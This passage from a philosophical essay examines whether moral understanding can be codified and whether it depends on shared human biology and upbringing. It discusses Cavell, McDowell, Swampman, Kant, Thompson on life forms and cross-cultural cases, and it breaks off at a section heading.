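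Cavell agrees that people who understand promising do not break promises on general utilitarian grounds, but he denies that promising is a practice one could justify or reform as a whole. Someone could make a case for allowing four strikes in baseball, but it is hard to imagine a comparable reform of promising. Rawls says promising is useful because it ties down the future so that people can coordinate their plans. Cavell replies that this would make promising a precondition of every institution rather than one institution among others. Stone (2018), in *Lewis and Cavell on ordinary language and academic philosophy*, reports Cavell's further point that a promisor does not hold an office. Nobody has to train or go through a special procedure to become one. Some promises do have an institutional form, since a state can change which contracts its courts enforce. But a contract would be of little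 use to people who did not already understand what giving one's word means.

When someone breaks a promise, people rarely argue about the rule that promises are binding. They ask whether he seriously promised, and whether something prevented him from keeping his word or he gave in to temptation. They may also ask whether he should have promised, or what he did to make up for the consequences. These questions concern the excuses, explanations and justifications we use for any conduct that goes wrong, which Cavell calls *elaboratives*. A child learns them while learning to answer for what she does, rather than as additions to the rules of promising.

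The rules of a game, applied by an umpire, separate what a player *must* do from what she *ought* to do to play well. In moral arguments, this distinction is often part of the dispute. I may say that I must help my sister even though this will offend a poor man, and you may answer that I ought not to help her if it offends him. No rule makes my "must" binding on you. Cavell says that I establish my position by declaring it. I could appeal to the rules of an institution, as a bank clerk might when she turns away a desperate customer. But the clerk is then refusing to let the moral question arise, and her refusal is itself a moral position for which she has to take responsibility.

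According to Mulhall, Cavell thinks Rawls makes our commitments look more fixed and more evident than they are. Arviv warns that this reading could suggest Cavell takes promises more lightly than Rawls does. In Arviv's view, Cavell thinks promising goes deeper in us than Rawls allows, which is why people can take its rules for granted and argue about the case. Arviv's reading is better, because a person who asks whether her friend was really prevented from coming is holding him to his promise.

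### Arguing without reaching agreement

Moral arguments often end in stalemate. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained this by saying that scientists disagree in their beliefs, whereas people who differ about ethics disagree in their attitudes. According to Stone, Cavell replies to this kind of view by rejecting two assumptions: that a rational argument must lead from premises everyone accepts to a conclusion everyone must accept, and that a moral argument aims at agreement about what someone ought to do.

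In one of Cavell's imagined conversations, a man has decided not to give someone a job he explicitly promised him. He says it would now be inconvenient to have this person around, and he has found someone better qualified. His friend objects that the other man is counting on the job, and threatens never to speak to him again. He replies that she is making too much of it, since he will find the man other work and give him some money. She says goodbye. (Cavell does not give the speakers a sex.)

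Neither of them has misused the word "promise" or made a mistake in logic, but the friend now knows what the man is prepared to do to someone who relies on him, and what he thinks makes up for it. Cavell writes that the point of assessing a moral claim is to determine what position someone is taking responsibility for, and whether the other person can respect it. Whether they go on living "in the same moral world" depends on the outcome. The friend could learn the man's position only because they shared an idea of what counts as a defence. If the man had said that he broke his promise because it was Tuesday, his friend would not have known what position he was taking.

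Cavell shows that an argument can be rational and useful without ending in agreement. His account does not settle who is right, since a man can take full responsibility for a cruel decision and describe it with perfect clarity. McDowell might say that such a man fails to see what his victim's suffering requires of him. McDowell thinks a virtuous person should be able to tell the right answer when there is a single one, but he does not suppose that every question has one.

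### What principles can still do

R. Jay Wallace, an American philosopher, examined McDowell's account in "Virtue, Reason, and Principle" (1991). The failure of codes does not show that there are no moral principles, because a principle need not work like a formula that produces a verdict. Someone may hold that lying always counts against an act but leave open how much. Such a principle can guide Daniel in all his cases by giving him something to consider, even though it doesn't settle what he should do.

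McDowell could reply that silencing limits this kind of principle too. When friends deceive a man about his surprise party, for instance, it is not obvious that the deceit counts even slightly against the party. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz accept that no finite set of principles stated in descriptive terms yields every moral verdict, but they argue against the idea that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

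Principles still matter, whoever is right about the surprise party. If Daniel defends breaking the husband's confidence by saying that the wife was about to sign a mortgage, he implies that a similar fact would matter in a similar case. If he denied this without naming a difference, his critics could fairly accuse him of favouritism. McDowell can accept this, because he rejects a complete code that would replace judgment but expects people who argue about hard cases to appeal to general considerations.

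Another proposal is to take principles directly from the virtues, such as the principle that any unjust or cruel act is wrong. These principles may well have no exceptions, but a person has to recognise injustice and cruelty before she can apply them, so they depend on the sensitivity that McDowell describes.

### The pattern that learners must find

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue against uncodifiability by appealing to how we learn. They begin with how new facts change our verdicts. For example, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge that he acted wrongly. Then we learn he had to break it to save a life, and decide he acted rightly. When we find out many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgment.

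They argue that people learn to make such judgments from a limited number of cases and then apply "right" to new ones. If right acts had nothing in common that one could describe without moral words, learners would have nothing to pick up, and their success with new cases would be inexplicable. They conclude that there must be a pattern, and that a sufficiently long description of it would be a principle. Learners may be unable to state the pattern, just as most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how.

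Defenders of McDowell often reply that right acts are *shapeless*, meaning that no similarity describable in non-moral terms unites them. On this view, only people who share certain concerns can see what kind acts have in common. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to abandon this idea. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that factors not specific to evaluation can explain the appearance of shapelessness. If so, that appearance is weak evidence for any special theory of ethics. This need not trouble a follower of Wittgenstein, since his remarks about rules applied to all words.

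Shapelessness does not fully answer the objection, because human reactions are natural facts too. A description of all of a competent judge's reactions, along with the acts she judges, should reveal some pattern in what she says, since she is a finite creature. But it would include the verdicts she gives when she is tired or prejudiced, and someone would still have to decide which of them were mistakes. It would also be useless to Daniel, who has to answer his friend before Friday. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore make it hard to maintain that moral judgments follow no pattern at all, but the practical form of uncodifiability survives, which is the claim that nobody could replace moral judgment with a set of rules and do just as well.

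### Blackburn on laughter

Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, thinks that moral judgments express attitudes rather than report something we perceive. In his *Reply: Rule-following and Moral Realism* (1981), he argued that McDowell's points about rules fit this view equally well. Nobody can say exactly what all funny things have in common, and a visitor without our sense of humour would not know how to apply the word "funny" to new cases. This needn't mean that funniness is a property we perceive. We are complicated creatures, and it would be no surprise if we shared a tendency to laugh at things that have nothing else in common. If so, the lack of a complete set of rules for kindness does not show that kind people perceive anything.

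McDowell answered in "Projection and Truth in Ethics" (1987) that we cannot explain the funny by starting from amusement, because we cannot say what amusement is without mentioning that people find things funny. We cannot define amusement by laughter alone, since people also laugh when they are nervous. This weakens the view that we can identify an attitude first and then project it onto the world, but it doesn't prove that funniness or moral requirements are there to perceive. On both Blackburn's view and McDowell's, someone who lacked the relevant responses could not learn to apply moral words to new cases, so a shared form of life is important whichever of them is right.

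In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn imagines men who call certain women "cute" and whose way of seeing them already includes condescension. He argues that a critic should be able to separate what these men notice from how they respond to it, and tell them that the response is wrong. If perception and attitude form a single sensitivity, as McDowell thinks, the men can reply that their critic fails to see what is cute.

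### Criticism from within

Blackburn's example illustrates a broader objection, that the view is conservative. If moral judgment rests on shared practices and there is no standpoint outside them, McDowell and Cavell may seem to endorse whatever people already do. No one could then justifiably criticize a village for thinking that obedience is a wife's chief virtue.

McDowell rejects only the demand to judge all our practices at once from outside them. In *Mind and World* he borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people improving their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. Someone can likewise use what she understands about respect to criticise what her friends call cute. McDowell's remark about selfish fantasy supports such criticism, because it gives people a reason to be suspicious of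 views that happen to suit them.

For example, English courts held for centuries that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, on the theory that she had consented by marrying him. The House of Lords rejected this rule in 1991. Critics could attack it without a standpoint outside the language, by asking what makes rape wrong in other cases and pointing out that a wife who refuses has not consented. They projected the word "rape" into a context from which custom had excluded it, and showed that there was no good reason to exclude it.

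The British philosopher Sabina Lovibond developed this kind of answer in *Realism and Imagination in Ethics* (1983) and *Ethical Formation* (2002). She thinks a moral upbringing can equip people to criticise the practices they grew up with. Parents who teach a daughter to ask whether a rule is fair cannot ensure she will ask this only about rules they dislike. She may take fairness more seriously than they do and criticise the way they divide the housework as unfair.

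For Cavell, the need for criticism comes from the same facts that he called terrifying. McDowell treats the terror as vertigo and wants to cure it. Falomi, in *Cavell on the Ethical Point of the Investigations*, explains the terror as fear of a responsibility. If our concepts depend on what matters to us, each of us has to ask whether she really shares the interests behind words such as "virtue", "marriage" or "democracy", or has gone along with them out of habit. Falomi says that no one can settle the answer in advance. Accepting that we have a form of life therefore means continuing to examine the one we inherited, rather than accepting every part of it.

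Laugier (2015), in *Voice as Form of Life and Life Form*, adds that agreement in language can break down. Anyone who says what "we" call a virtue claims to speak for others, and the others may refuse. But if others always speak for a woman, she will seem to consent even when she does not. A wife in the village who says of obedience, "That is not what I call a virtue", denies her neighbours the right to speak for her. They may answer that she has misunderstood the word, but then they have to explain why obedience deserves more praise in her than in her husband.

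Criticism from within a practice has to draw on something its members already understand, and they have to be willing to listen. The masters Wittgenstein imagined, who laughed at the suggestion that their slaves had souls, already knew what it was like to have a complaint ignored, at least by one another. A critic could appeal to that experience and still fail to persuade them. A principle from outside their practices might work no better, since the masters would have to accept it and then recognise the slaves as people to whom it applied.

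## The argument from shared biology and upbringing

Put together, the claims of Wittgenstein, Cavell and McDowell make a single argument, though none of the three set it out in this form.

1. Any finite set of examples leaves open how to go on. (Wittgenstein, about words and rules of every kind.)
2. In morals, no code that people could state and follow closes this gap. (McDowell, after Aristotle.)
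3. People mostly go on alike all the same, because they share responses and practices. (Wittgenstein and Cavell about language, McDowell about morals.)
4. Human beings owe these responses and practices to a common biology and to upbringing. (All three suggest this, but as a claim about causes it is reconstruction.)
5. So mutual moral understanding depends on shared biology and shared upbringing. (Reconstruction.)

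McDowell comes closest to the conclusion when he says that teaching from a few instances works "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". He describes what happens with that background but leaves open what would happen without it. Cavell makes the stronger claim that human speech and community rest on nothing else, though he too is speaking of *human* speech.

Wittgenstein would not have offered the fourth premise as a discovery, since he denied that he was doing natural science. The premise also doesn't specify how much biology and upbringing each contribute. If Cecilia Heyes is right that babies have to learn even to imitate, upbringing explains some of what Malcolm attributed to instinct, but the two together could still produce the responses.

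### Acquiring, having and recognising

The claim that moral understanding depends on a shared background could mean that a being needs that background to *acquire* moral understanding, that it needs the background to *have* such understanding, or that other people can *recognise* moral understanding in a being only if they share its background.

The first three premises support the claim about acquiring moral understanding. A girl who has heard "unfair" applied to five playground incidents will apply it correctly to wages only if she and her teachers already tend to find the same things similar. If they don't, her teachers can only give her more examples and rules. The fourth premise is about where human learners get this tendency.

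The claim about having moral understanding is stronger, because people sometimes need help to learn something and can then do without it, as when a child learns to ride a bicycle with stabilisers and later takes them off. But the gap that the first premise describes recurs in every new case. If McDowell is right that no adequate code exists, a judge who lost all her sense of what is outrageous, petty or kind could not fall back on one. Nor could she tell from memory which old cases the next one resembled. So she needs these responses for as long as she judges. This does not show that she must have acquired them in childhood or from human parents.

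Wittgenstein's remark about the common behaviour of mankind (PI §206) supports the claim about recognition. He also imagines people who talk only to themselves as they work, and an explorer who learns their language because their words fit their actions. *Ends of Life* (2023) describes a related case, in which each person's running commentary is about private sensations and matches nobody else's. The explorer loses patience and stamps on someone's toes. If his commentary changed in a way she could take for pain or outrage, she would have a shared pattern to start from. It does not change, so she has no grounds for calling the sounds a commentary. An explorer looking for a people's word for "unfair" would be equally lost if they never protested, blamed anyone or apologised.

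*Ends of Life* then questions whether such beings are sensate at all. This is premature, because the explorer's failure might be due to her own limits. Similarly, if we could not recognise moral understanding in other beings, it would not follow that they lacked it. Recognition may also not require fully sharing their sense of what matters. McDowell writes that understanding what someone did means being able to share, "or at least comprehend", her sense of what matters in the situation. A woman who feels no loyalty to any regiment can still see why her husband drives four hours to an old comrade's funeral.

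### From "this is how humans do it" to "nothing else could"

The argument reaches shared responses by elimination. Neither examples nor codes close the gap, so the learner's own responses must. This shows what the responses have to do, but not where they have to come from. Vision is a useful comparison because it has evolved independently several times on Earth. Octopuses see well, although our last common ancestor with them had no eye like theirs. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from how human beings came to see that only their relatives can see.

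The claim that only humans could have moral understanding therefore needs the further premise that responses of the right kind could not exist without a human childhood or a human body. Philosophers usually test claims like this with imaginary cases, one about childhood and one about the body.

### Swampman

The American philosopher Donald Davidson told the story of Swampman in his 1986 lecture "Knowing One's Own Mind". Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by pure coincidence the tree becomes an exact physical replica of him. The replica leaves the swamp, greets his friends in English, moves into his house and writes articles on his usual subjects. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson insists that the replica cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them. He also says it does not mean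 anything by "house", because it never learned the word in surroundings that would have given it a meaning. Davidson does not see how the replica can have any thoughts.

Davidson's Swampman story, though not about ethics, separates an upbringing from its results. Suppose Swampman sees a man push past an old woman in a taxi queue. It says "That's unfair" and offers her its own place. It would judge every later case as Davidson would have, because it has all the habits of perception and feeling that his childhood gave him. If it nevertheless understands nothing, an actual upbringing is necessary for moral understanding.

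Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, also makes thought depend on history. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) quotes Davidson's verdict beside a similar story of her own, in which molecules form a person's double by cosmic accident. She had denied that such a double has beliefs, because it lacks the evolutionary past that gives beliefs their function. Many philosophers cannot accept this. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which tries to weaken their intuition, reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues. Their main reason for not adopting theories like Millikan's was the implication that Swampman would have no contentful mental states, which they found wildly implausible.

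A reader of Language Log defended Davidson's side by comparing Swampman to dice that happen to show one's telephone number. Nobody would say that the dice know the number. But the next throw would show a different one, while Swampman would keep responding correctly. If a friend moved house, it would learn the new address as easily as Davidson would have. Swampman's responses to new cases are not accidental, even though its origin was. The comparison is therefore a weak objection to its moral understanding, since judging new cases is a large part of moral understanding.

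Wittgenstein's own remarks do not clearly favour Davidson. In notes from the early 1930s, published as *Philosophical Grammar*, he wrote that the way people learn a language is not contained in their use of it, just as a cause is not contained in its effect. In his remarks on signposts, he also distinguishes a walker's training from the custom that makes turning left a case of following the sign. Swampman has had no training, but it walks into a town where people use signposts. If the lightning had created it on an uninhabited planet, its movements would not belong to any custom. So a follower of Wittgenstein has good reason to require an existing practice, but much less reason to require that each participant entered it as a child.

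Some parts of moral life do depend on the individual's past. If Davidson promised a student a reference, Swampman would seem to remember the promise and feel bound by it, but Swampman never made it. It also never did the things it feels remorse for. It is wrong about its obligations, much as someone with a false memory is, but this doesn't show that it fails to understand what an obligation is.

Another paper, *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, rejects the thought experiment. It argues that the story ignores its own conditions, above all that the replica comes into being suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. If that is right, the story cannot show whether understanding requires an upbringing, and those who say that nothing without a childhood could understand still bear the burden of proof.

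### The same judgments from other feelings

For the other half of the claim, suppose a visitor from another planet has a different body from ours and has never felt pity, guilt or indignation. When it sees cruelty, it feels roughly what a musician feels on hearing a wrong note. It has lived among us for years, and its moral judgments about queues, wages, wills and broken confidences agree with ours.

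One objection is that the visitor may stop agreeing with us tomorrow, as the pupil stopped agreeing with his teacher at 1000, but our neighbours may too. A better objection is that moral understanding includes grasping *why* an act is wrong. The visitor can say that pulling the cat's tail is wrong because it hurts the cat. If we ask why that matters, it says that hurting a cat for fun jars horribly. A human asked the same question soon runs out of reasons too.

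Asking what would satisfy the visitor is more revealing. Like a musician who is content once a wrong note has been corrected, the visitor may feel that everything is in order again when a thief gives back the money with a shrug, even though the victim is still waiting for an apology. It would then disagree with us about remorse and forgiveness. Or the visitor may also want the thief to be sorry, for the victim's sake, and may go and sit with the victim afterwards. In that case, its feeling plays the same role in its life as pity and indignation play in ours, and only the sensation and the organ that produces it differ.

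Neither outcome shows that moral understanding requires human biology. The example does show that correct verdicts on a list of cases are not enough, because the responses must also be connected to one another as ours are. Cavell's list of what we share includes a sense of humour, of what counts as a rebuke and of when a remark is an appeal, so a being with quite different feelings is unlikely to match us throughout. The claim that "nothing else could" is stronger, because it rules out the possibility of a match.

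People do not all judge from the same feelings. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) describes a man so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. The man helps someone anyway, because it is his duty. Kant thinks this is the first time his help has genuine moral worth.

### Kant and rational beings as such

For Kant, morality still binds the grieving man who has lost his sympathy, because its authority does not come from human feeling. He says in the preface to the *Groundwork* that the command not to lie must hold for all rational beings, not only humans. If the command depended on a trait peculiar to our species, it would bind us only as long as we had that trait. A moral law has to hold necessarily, so it must be grounded in reason, which every rational being has.

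Kant offers a moral test that doesn't mention feelings. He says we should act only on a principle that we could at the same time will to be a universal law. Consider a man who needs money and thinks about borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan by making one. He can act on his principle only while others do not, so he is making an exception of himself. A being with a different biology and upbringing could follow this reasoning as well as a human could, provided it also borrowed and made promises.

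The view has an obvious attraction. If a traveller from another species begged for his life, it would be strange to reply that his ancestry settles whether killing him is wrong. Kant can also explain how people can criticise the feelings and upbringing that formed them. He need not deny that upbringing matters, and philosophers in his tradition write about it. *Parents and Peers* (Ray, 2025), for example, sets out a Kantian account of moral development. A child may need parents to learn a requirement that does not depend on parents, just as she needs a teacher to learn a theorem.

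Kant anticipated part of the rule-following problem. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he observes that if we needed a rule to tell us how to apply a rule, we would need another rule to apply that one. He concludes that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn by instruction. A doctor may know all the rules of medicine and still fail to see that one of them applies to his patient. Kant says that examples sharpen judgment, and he compares them to the frames that help infants walk.

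This is a considerable concession to the first premise, and it raises a problem for Kant's own test. Daniel, who knows in confidence that his friend's husband has lost his job, has to decide what principle he would be acting on if he told her. "Betray a confidence when it suits you" fails the test, but "Warn a friend who is about to sign a mortgage on false assumptions" seems to pass. Both describe the same act, and the test provides no way to choose between them. Daniel needs a sense of what matters in the case before he can apply it. Kantians can say that reason sets the standard, but they have to admit that a rational being with no such sense could not use that standard.

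Kantians must admit that much of the content of morality depends on what the beings it applies to are like. Creatures who could not be hurt or deceived would have little use for rules against cruelty or lying. Kant accepted something like this, since he held that applying morality to human beings requires knowledge of human nature. Two rational species might therefore endorse his principle and still find each other's conduct baffling.

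### Thompson on the human life form

The American philosopher Michael Thompson has developed the most direct alternative to Kant. By a "life form" he means the kind of living thing an individual belongs to, which is narrower than Wittgenstein's "form of life" and corresponds to Cavell's biological axis. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson begins with a naturalist who discovers a new jellyfish and writes down how "the umbrella jelly" lives. She may write that its egg develops into a polyp and then into an adult, even though almost all the eggs die first. Her sentence describes how this kind of life goes, not how often it goes that way, and so gives her a standard by which a particular jelly with a broken tentacle is defective.

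Thompson defends a view he finds in Elizabeth Anscombe, Rosalind Hursthouse and Philippa Foot, on which moral judgments have the same logical form. To call someone unjust is to say that something is wrong with her will, as a *human* will. What counts as sound depends on the life form, so a gait that is healthy in a tortoise would be lameness in a hare. By the same reasoning, Thompson says, we have no idea what would count as a reason for action among Martians. In Plato's dialogues, Callicles and Thrasymachus argue that justice is a mere convention that harms those who practise it. Thompson rejects this for human beings but suggests that his allies should "confess to immoralism about the Martians", since those arguments might be exactly right for them.

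One objection to Thompson is that he turns ethics into zoology. McDowell's rational wolf could ask why facts about wolves should decide what it does. Thompson answers that observation is not the only way people know their own life form. I know that I am hungry without studying my behaviour, and so I also know something about the kind of creature I am, since only a creature whose form of life includes hunger can be hungry. He thinks moral knowledge could be similar. It would be knowledge of how human beings reason well, and a person would gain it by using their own capacity to reason.

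Thompson himself says that this opens a possibility without establishing it. He also grants that we can tell a sound upbringing from a damaging one only by using practical judgments that our own upbringing has shaped. He leaves for another occasion what he calls the very difficult problem of how local practices bring a person to grasp what is right for human beings in general. The fourth premise, which combines biology and upbringing, raises the same problem.

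### Justice between different kinds of rational being

In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Thompson asks what must be true of two beings if one of them can wrong the other. It would be wrong to kill a woman called Sylvia to move up one place on the waiting list for law school, and just as wrong to kill her for organs that would save five patients. Either killer would also wrong Sylvia herself, whereas a man who illegally demolishes a listed building does not wrong the building.

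Thompson argues that two beings can stand in this relation only if they come under a single order of justice and it is no accident that beings of their sort can grasp it. He imagines two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the "Schlombards", whose laws of contract are identical by coincidence. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet on a pass, perform the customary ceremony and shake hands. Each believes they have made a contract. Thompson says they have not, because one is thinking of an obligation under Lombard law and the other of an obligation under a different law with the same content.

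Shared custom, to which the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume traced justice, is one candidate for a common order that includes Sylvia and everyone who might wrong her. Thompson objects that only our sympathy would then protect outsiders, and a well-meaning imperialist could kill a few of them to give the rest better institutions. The same objection applies to anyone who identifies a form of life with a culture and uses it to determine who can be wronged. On the Aristotelian view that Thompson associates with Foot, the common order is the human life form. It covers every human being, whatever their customs, but excludes Martians. It even excludes "twin humans", creatures exactly like us who evolved separately on another planet, because they bear a different life form with the same features.

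Kantians include all rational agents. Thompson replies that rational agents on different planets could have become rational independently, so any match between their ideas of justice would be a coincidence like the one in the Alps. He concludes that all three accounts run into serious difficulty.

His reply to the Kantians is not decisive. Two mathematicians who had never been in contact could both prove that there is no largest prime number, and their agreement would be no coincidence, because each followed a valid proof. Contract law varies from country to country, so the Alpine example is weak evidence about requirements that reason might impose everywhere. But the Kantian then has to show that people could likewise reach the same requirements of justice independently, through valid reasoning. McDowell would add that even a proof convinces only people who see each step as another case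 of the same thing, so the mathematicians must already share that way of seeing the steps.

The twin humans are a problem for the Aristotelian side. Suppose one of them crash-lands here, and a man kills her for her oxygen while she begs him not to. On the species view, he may have acted viciously, but he has not wronged her as he would have wronged Sylvia. That is very hard to believe, because she cries out as we do, and he would have to suppress the same response he has to other people. Anyone who holds the species view must accept this result, and also that a Martian who killed a human being for convenience might have no defect as a Martian.

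Wittgenstein's followers can avoid both results by giving weight to shared responses rather than descent. The twin human has those responses. The visitor who never felt pity has them too, if it wants the thief to be sorry for the victim's sake. But Wittgenstein's followers must then give up the idea that belonging to our species, or having grown up among us, is necessary in itself. They must also concede that their argument is about who can understand moral claims and doesn't settle whom those claims protect. Thompson himself notes that people can wrong the dullest infant in many of the ways they can wrong Sylvia, although the infant understands nothing about justice.

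## Moral understanding between people who differ

People differ enough from one another to test how much of a background they must share for moral understanding. Some grow up among adults who teach them to hide what they feel. Others, such as autistic people, respond differently to faces and voices from early childhood. The argument from shared biology and upbringing could support a claim about acquiring moral understanding, having it, or recognising it in others, and a case that supports one of these claims may have no bearing on another.

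### A tribe that shows no feeling

In *Zettel* §383 Wittgenstein imagines a tribe that considers showing emotion childish and strictly trains children from an early age not to do it. Nobody talks about pain, least of all to speculate that someone might be in pain. The others laugh at or punish anyone who complains.

The people in Wittgenstein's imagined tribe never suspect anyone of faking pain. We care whether pain is faked because only real pain excuses someone from work. In the tribe, complaining is already so disgraceful that pretence could not make it worse. Wittgenstein has them call pretence a ridiculous concept, like distinguishing murder with one bullet from murder with three. In §387 he concludes that an upbringing quite different from ours could be the basis of quite different concepts. He adds that life would run differently there and that other things would interest people.

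In §380 Wittgenstein describes a tribe with two concepts where we have one, "pain". They use one for visible injuries, which they treat with nursing and pity, and the other for such things as stomach-ache, which amuse them. Wittgenstein responds to the objection that they have missed a similarity by asking whether it is important to them, and whether it has to be. A mother there who bandaged her son's cut and laughed at his cramps would be using both words correctly. A visitor who thought her cruel could not say she had misunderstood the words, though he could point out that the boy turns pale and doubles up in both cases.

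In §390 Wittgenstein explains that people without any expression of feeling would seem to have nothing human about them because we could not make ourselves understood to them even as well as we can to a dog. The tribe in §383 is less alien. We know what ridicule, punishment and disgrace are, and the training would have no purpose unless the children began by crying. The example supports the claim that people acquire moral concepts through upbringing, since a child who grew up there could hardly learn what is wrong with malingering. It gives much less support to the claim that only people who share a background can recognise each other's morality, because a reader can follow the tribe's morality after a few lines.

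### Finding one's feet

In PPF §325 Wittgenstein says that one human being can be a complete enigma to another. We learn this, he says, when we come to a country with entirely strange traditions, even if we have mastered its language. We don't understand the people and cannot "find our feet with them". This is not because we don't know what they are saying to themselves. A traveller who could hear her hosts' every silent thought might still not see why her question had embarrassed everyone at the table.

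In *Never in Anger* (1970), the American anthropologist Jean Briggs described living with the Utku, a small Inuit group in northern Canada who disapprove of anger in anyone past early childhood. A family had adopted her as a daughter. Some visiting fishermen who had already damaged one of the Utku's canoes asked to borrow another, and Briggs told them off on her hosts' behalf. Her hosts quietly avoided her for about three months. They became friendly again after an acquaintance explained in a letter that she had been angry for their sake. The explanation worked because the Utku understood acting for someone else's sake, even though they would not have done it by losing their temper.

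In *Form(s) Of Life*, van Brakel compares the Utku with the people of Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll. For the Utku, anger is never justified, whereas the Ifaluk have a concept that he glosses as "justified anger". He sees no reason to take the English word "anger" as the standard and say that everyone feels anger and only the moral verdict varies. One could just as well start from the Ifaluk concept and treat the English one as a variant of it. He concludes that human forms of life resemble one another in many ways without having a common core.

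His evidence includes a meeting from James Cook's second voyage. In April 1773, a man holding a club called out to Cook's boat from a rock in New Zealand. Cook landed unarmed and held out sheets of white paper. The man trembled but took them, and Cook embraced him and touched noses with him. Two women joined them, and the group talked for half an hour, though neither side understood much. When the visitors offered fish and wildfowl, the younger woman threw the birds back into the boat one by one to show that her group did not want them.

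Cook already knew the local greeting, so the two sides had something to start from. But he could also see that the man was afraid, and the man could see that Cook meant no harm. Van Brakel thinks that what counts as similar is whatever people in such meetings recognise as similar. He is right that this doesn't require one thing that all human beings share. Cook may have had one thing in common with the man on the rock and something else with a Tahitian. Recognition therefore requires only enough overlap between the people who meet.

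### Birth, sex and death

Winch's "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964) is about peoples whose practices look irrational to outsiders. His main example is the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had studied. To find out whether a neighbour was bewitching them, the Azande gave poison to a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer. Evans-Pritchard thought they reasoned well enough but were wrong about reality, because there are no witches. Winch objected that Evans-Pritchard was judging Zande life by the standards of science, which is only one human activity among many. *Synopsis of Winch* quotes his view that the "onus is on us to extend our understanding" until it has room for the Zande category of magic.

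The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre saw the rites that Azande performed over their crops as a failed technique for growing food. Winch thought this ignored what crops mean in a farmer's life. After a bad harvest, a farmer may envy his neighbour or suspect him of malice, and the rites let people express such dangers and carry on living together. Winch compares the rites with a Christian's prayer for something he badly wants. A believer who prays "if it be Thy will" is accepting that he cannot control what happens, rather than trying to control it. Winch does not claim that magic and prayer are alike in every respect.

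MacIntyre could not make sense of a report that some Aboriginal Australians carried a stick or stone which they treated as their soul. A man who lost his would anoint himself as people anoint the dead. Winch asks the reader to imagine a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair, loses it and asks her to forgive him. Husbands and wives can feel much the same about a lost wedding ring. An outsider can start from this comparison when trying to understand the stick, though it does not explain what the stick means.

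Winch thinks outsiders can always look for such a beginning in birth, death and sexual relations, which he calls *limiting notions*. He took the idea from the eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who observed that all nations, however remote from each other, have some religion, hold solemn marriages and bury their dead. These notions fix what Winch calls the "ethical space" of a human life, a phrase that *The Good and Bad in Sexual Relations* re-examines. My death, for example, ends my power to do good or evil, so it is more than an event that other people will witness. My birth gives me a mother, and perhaps brothers, to whom I have obligations I never agreed to.

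Winch also concludes that attitudes of approval and disapproval are not enough to make a morality, and that it matters what they are about. Suppose the members of some society felt about hair length as we do about sexual conduct, and hair had no connection with anything else in their lives. Winch denies that we could call this concern moral, however passionate it was. The story of Samson is not a counterexample, because his hair has a good deal to do with his vow and with Delilah.

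This supports a mild form of the claim about recognition. An outsider must know what it is to bury a parent, but she need not share the people's funeral customs, or even approve of them. A common starting point also does not guarantee agreement. Two peoples may both grieve for their dead and still disagree about whether a widow should remarry.

### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

Winch assumes that outsiders can come to understand another way of life. Davidson argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) that this must be possible, rejecting the idea that some people might think in a way we could not understand at all. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language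 we could not translate at all.

Davidson asks what would make such sounds a language. One suggestion is that a language organises the world. But organising a cupboard means arranging the things in it, and if the alien language sorts things that we can also pick out, we can begin to translate it. Another suggestion is that a language fits the facts or the evidence, which Davidson thinks only means that its sentences are true. An alien scheme would then be a set of sentences, most of them true, that we cannot translate.

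Davidson rejects this too, using an idea from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German must yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. Davidson infers that we cannot understand truth in a language independently of translation, so we cannot make sense of a language that is true and wholly untranslatable.

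Partial failures of translation are more common. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but in different positions. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. You can decide this only by assuming that he is right about most other things. Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*, and Davidson thinks an interpreter must make it. In *Charity Goes Deep*, Avramides (2025) looks to Cavell for an account of why charity is not optional.

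The same reasoning applies to moral words. If an Utku man calls Briggs childish for defending his canoe, she has to decide whether his word means something other than "childish" or whether he disagrees with her about anger. She can decide only if she understands much else that he says about children, visitors and boats. "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) extended Davidson's principle of charity, the assumption that people are mostly right, to what people value. This still leaves room for serious disagreement about particular values. The Azande and Evans-Pritchard could agree about thousands of ordinary matters and still disagree about whether poisoning a chicken can answer a question.

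*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* objects that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to believe that a community is speaking a language with whether it is speaking one. The objection is a good one and applies equally to moral understanding. Davidson's argument therefore supports the claim about recognizing moral understanding but leaves open what a being needs to *have* it.

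### Whether "we" has an outside

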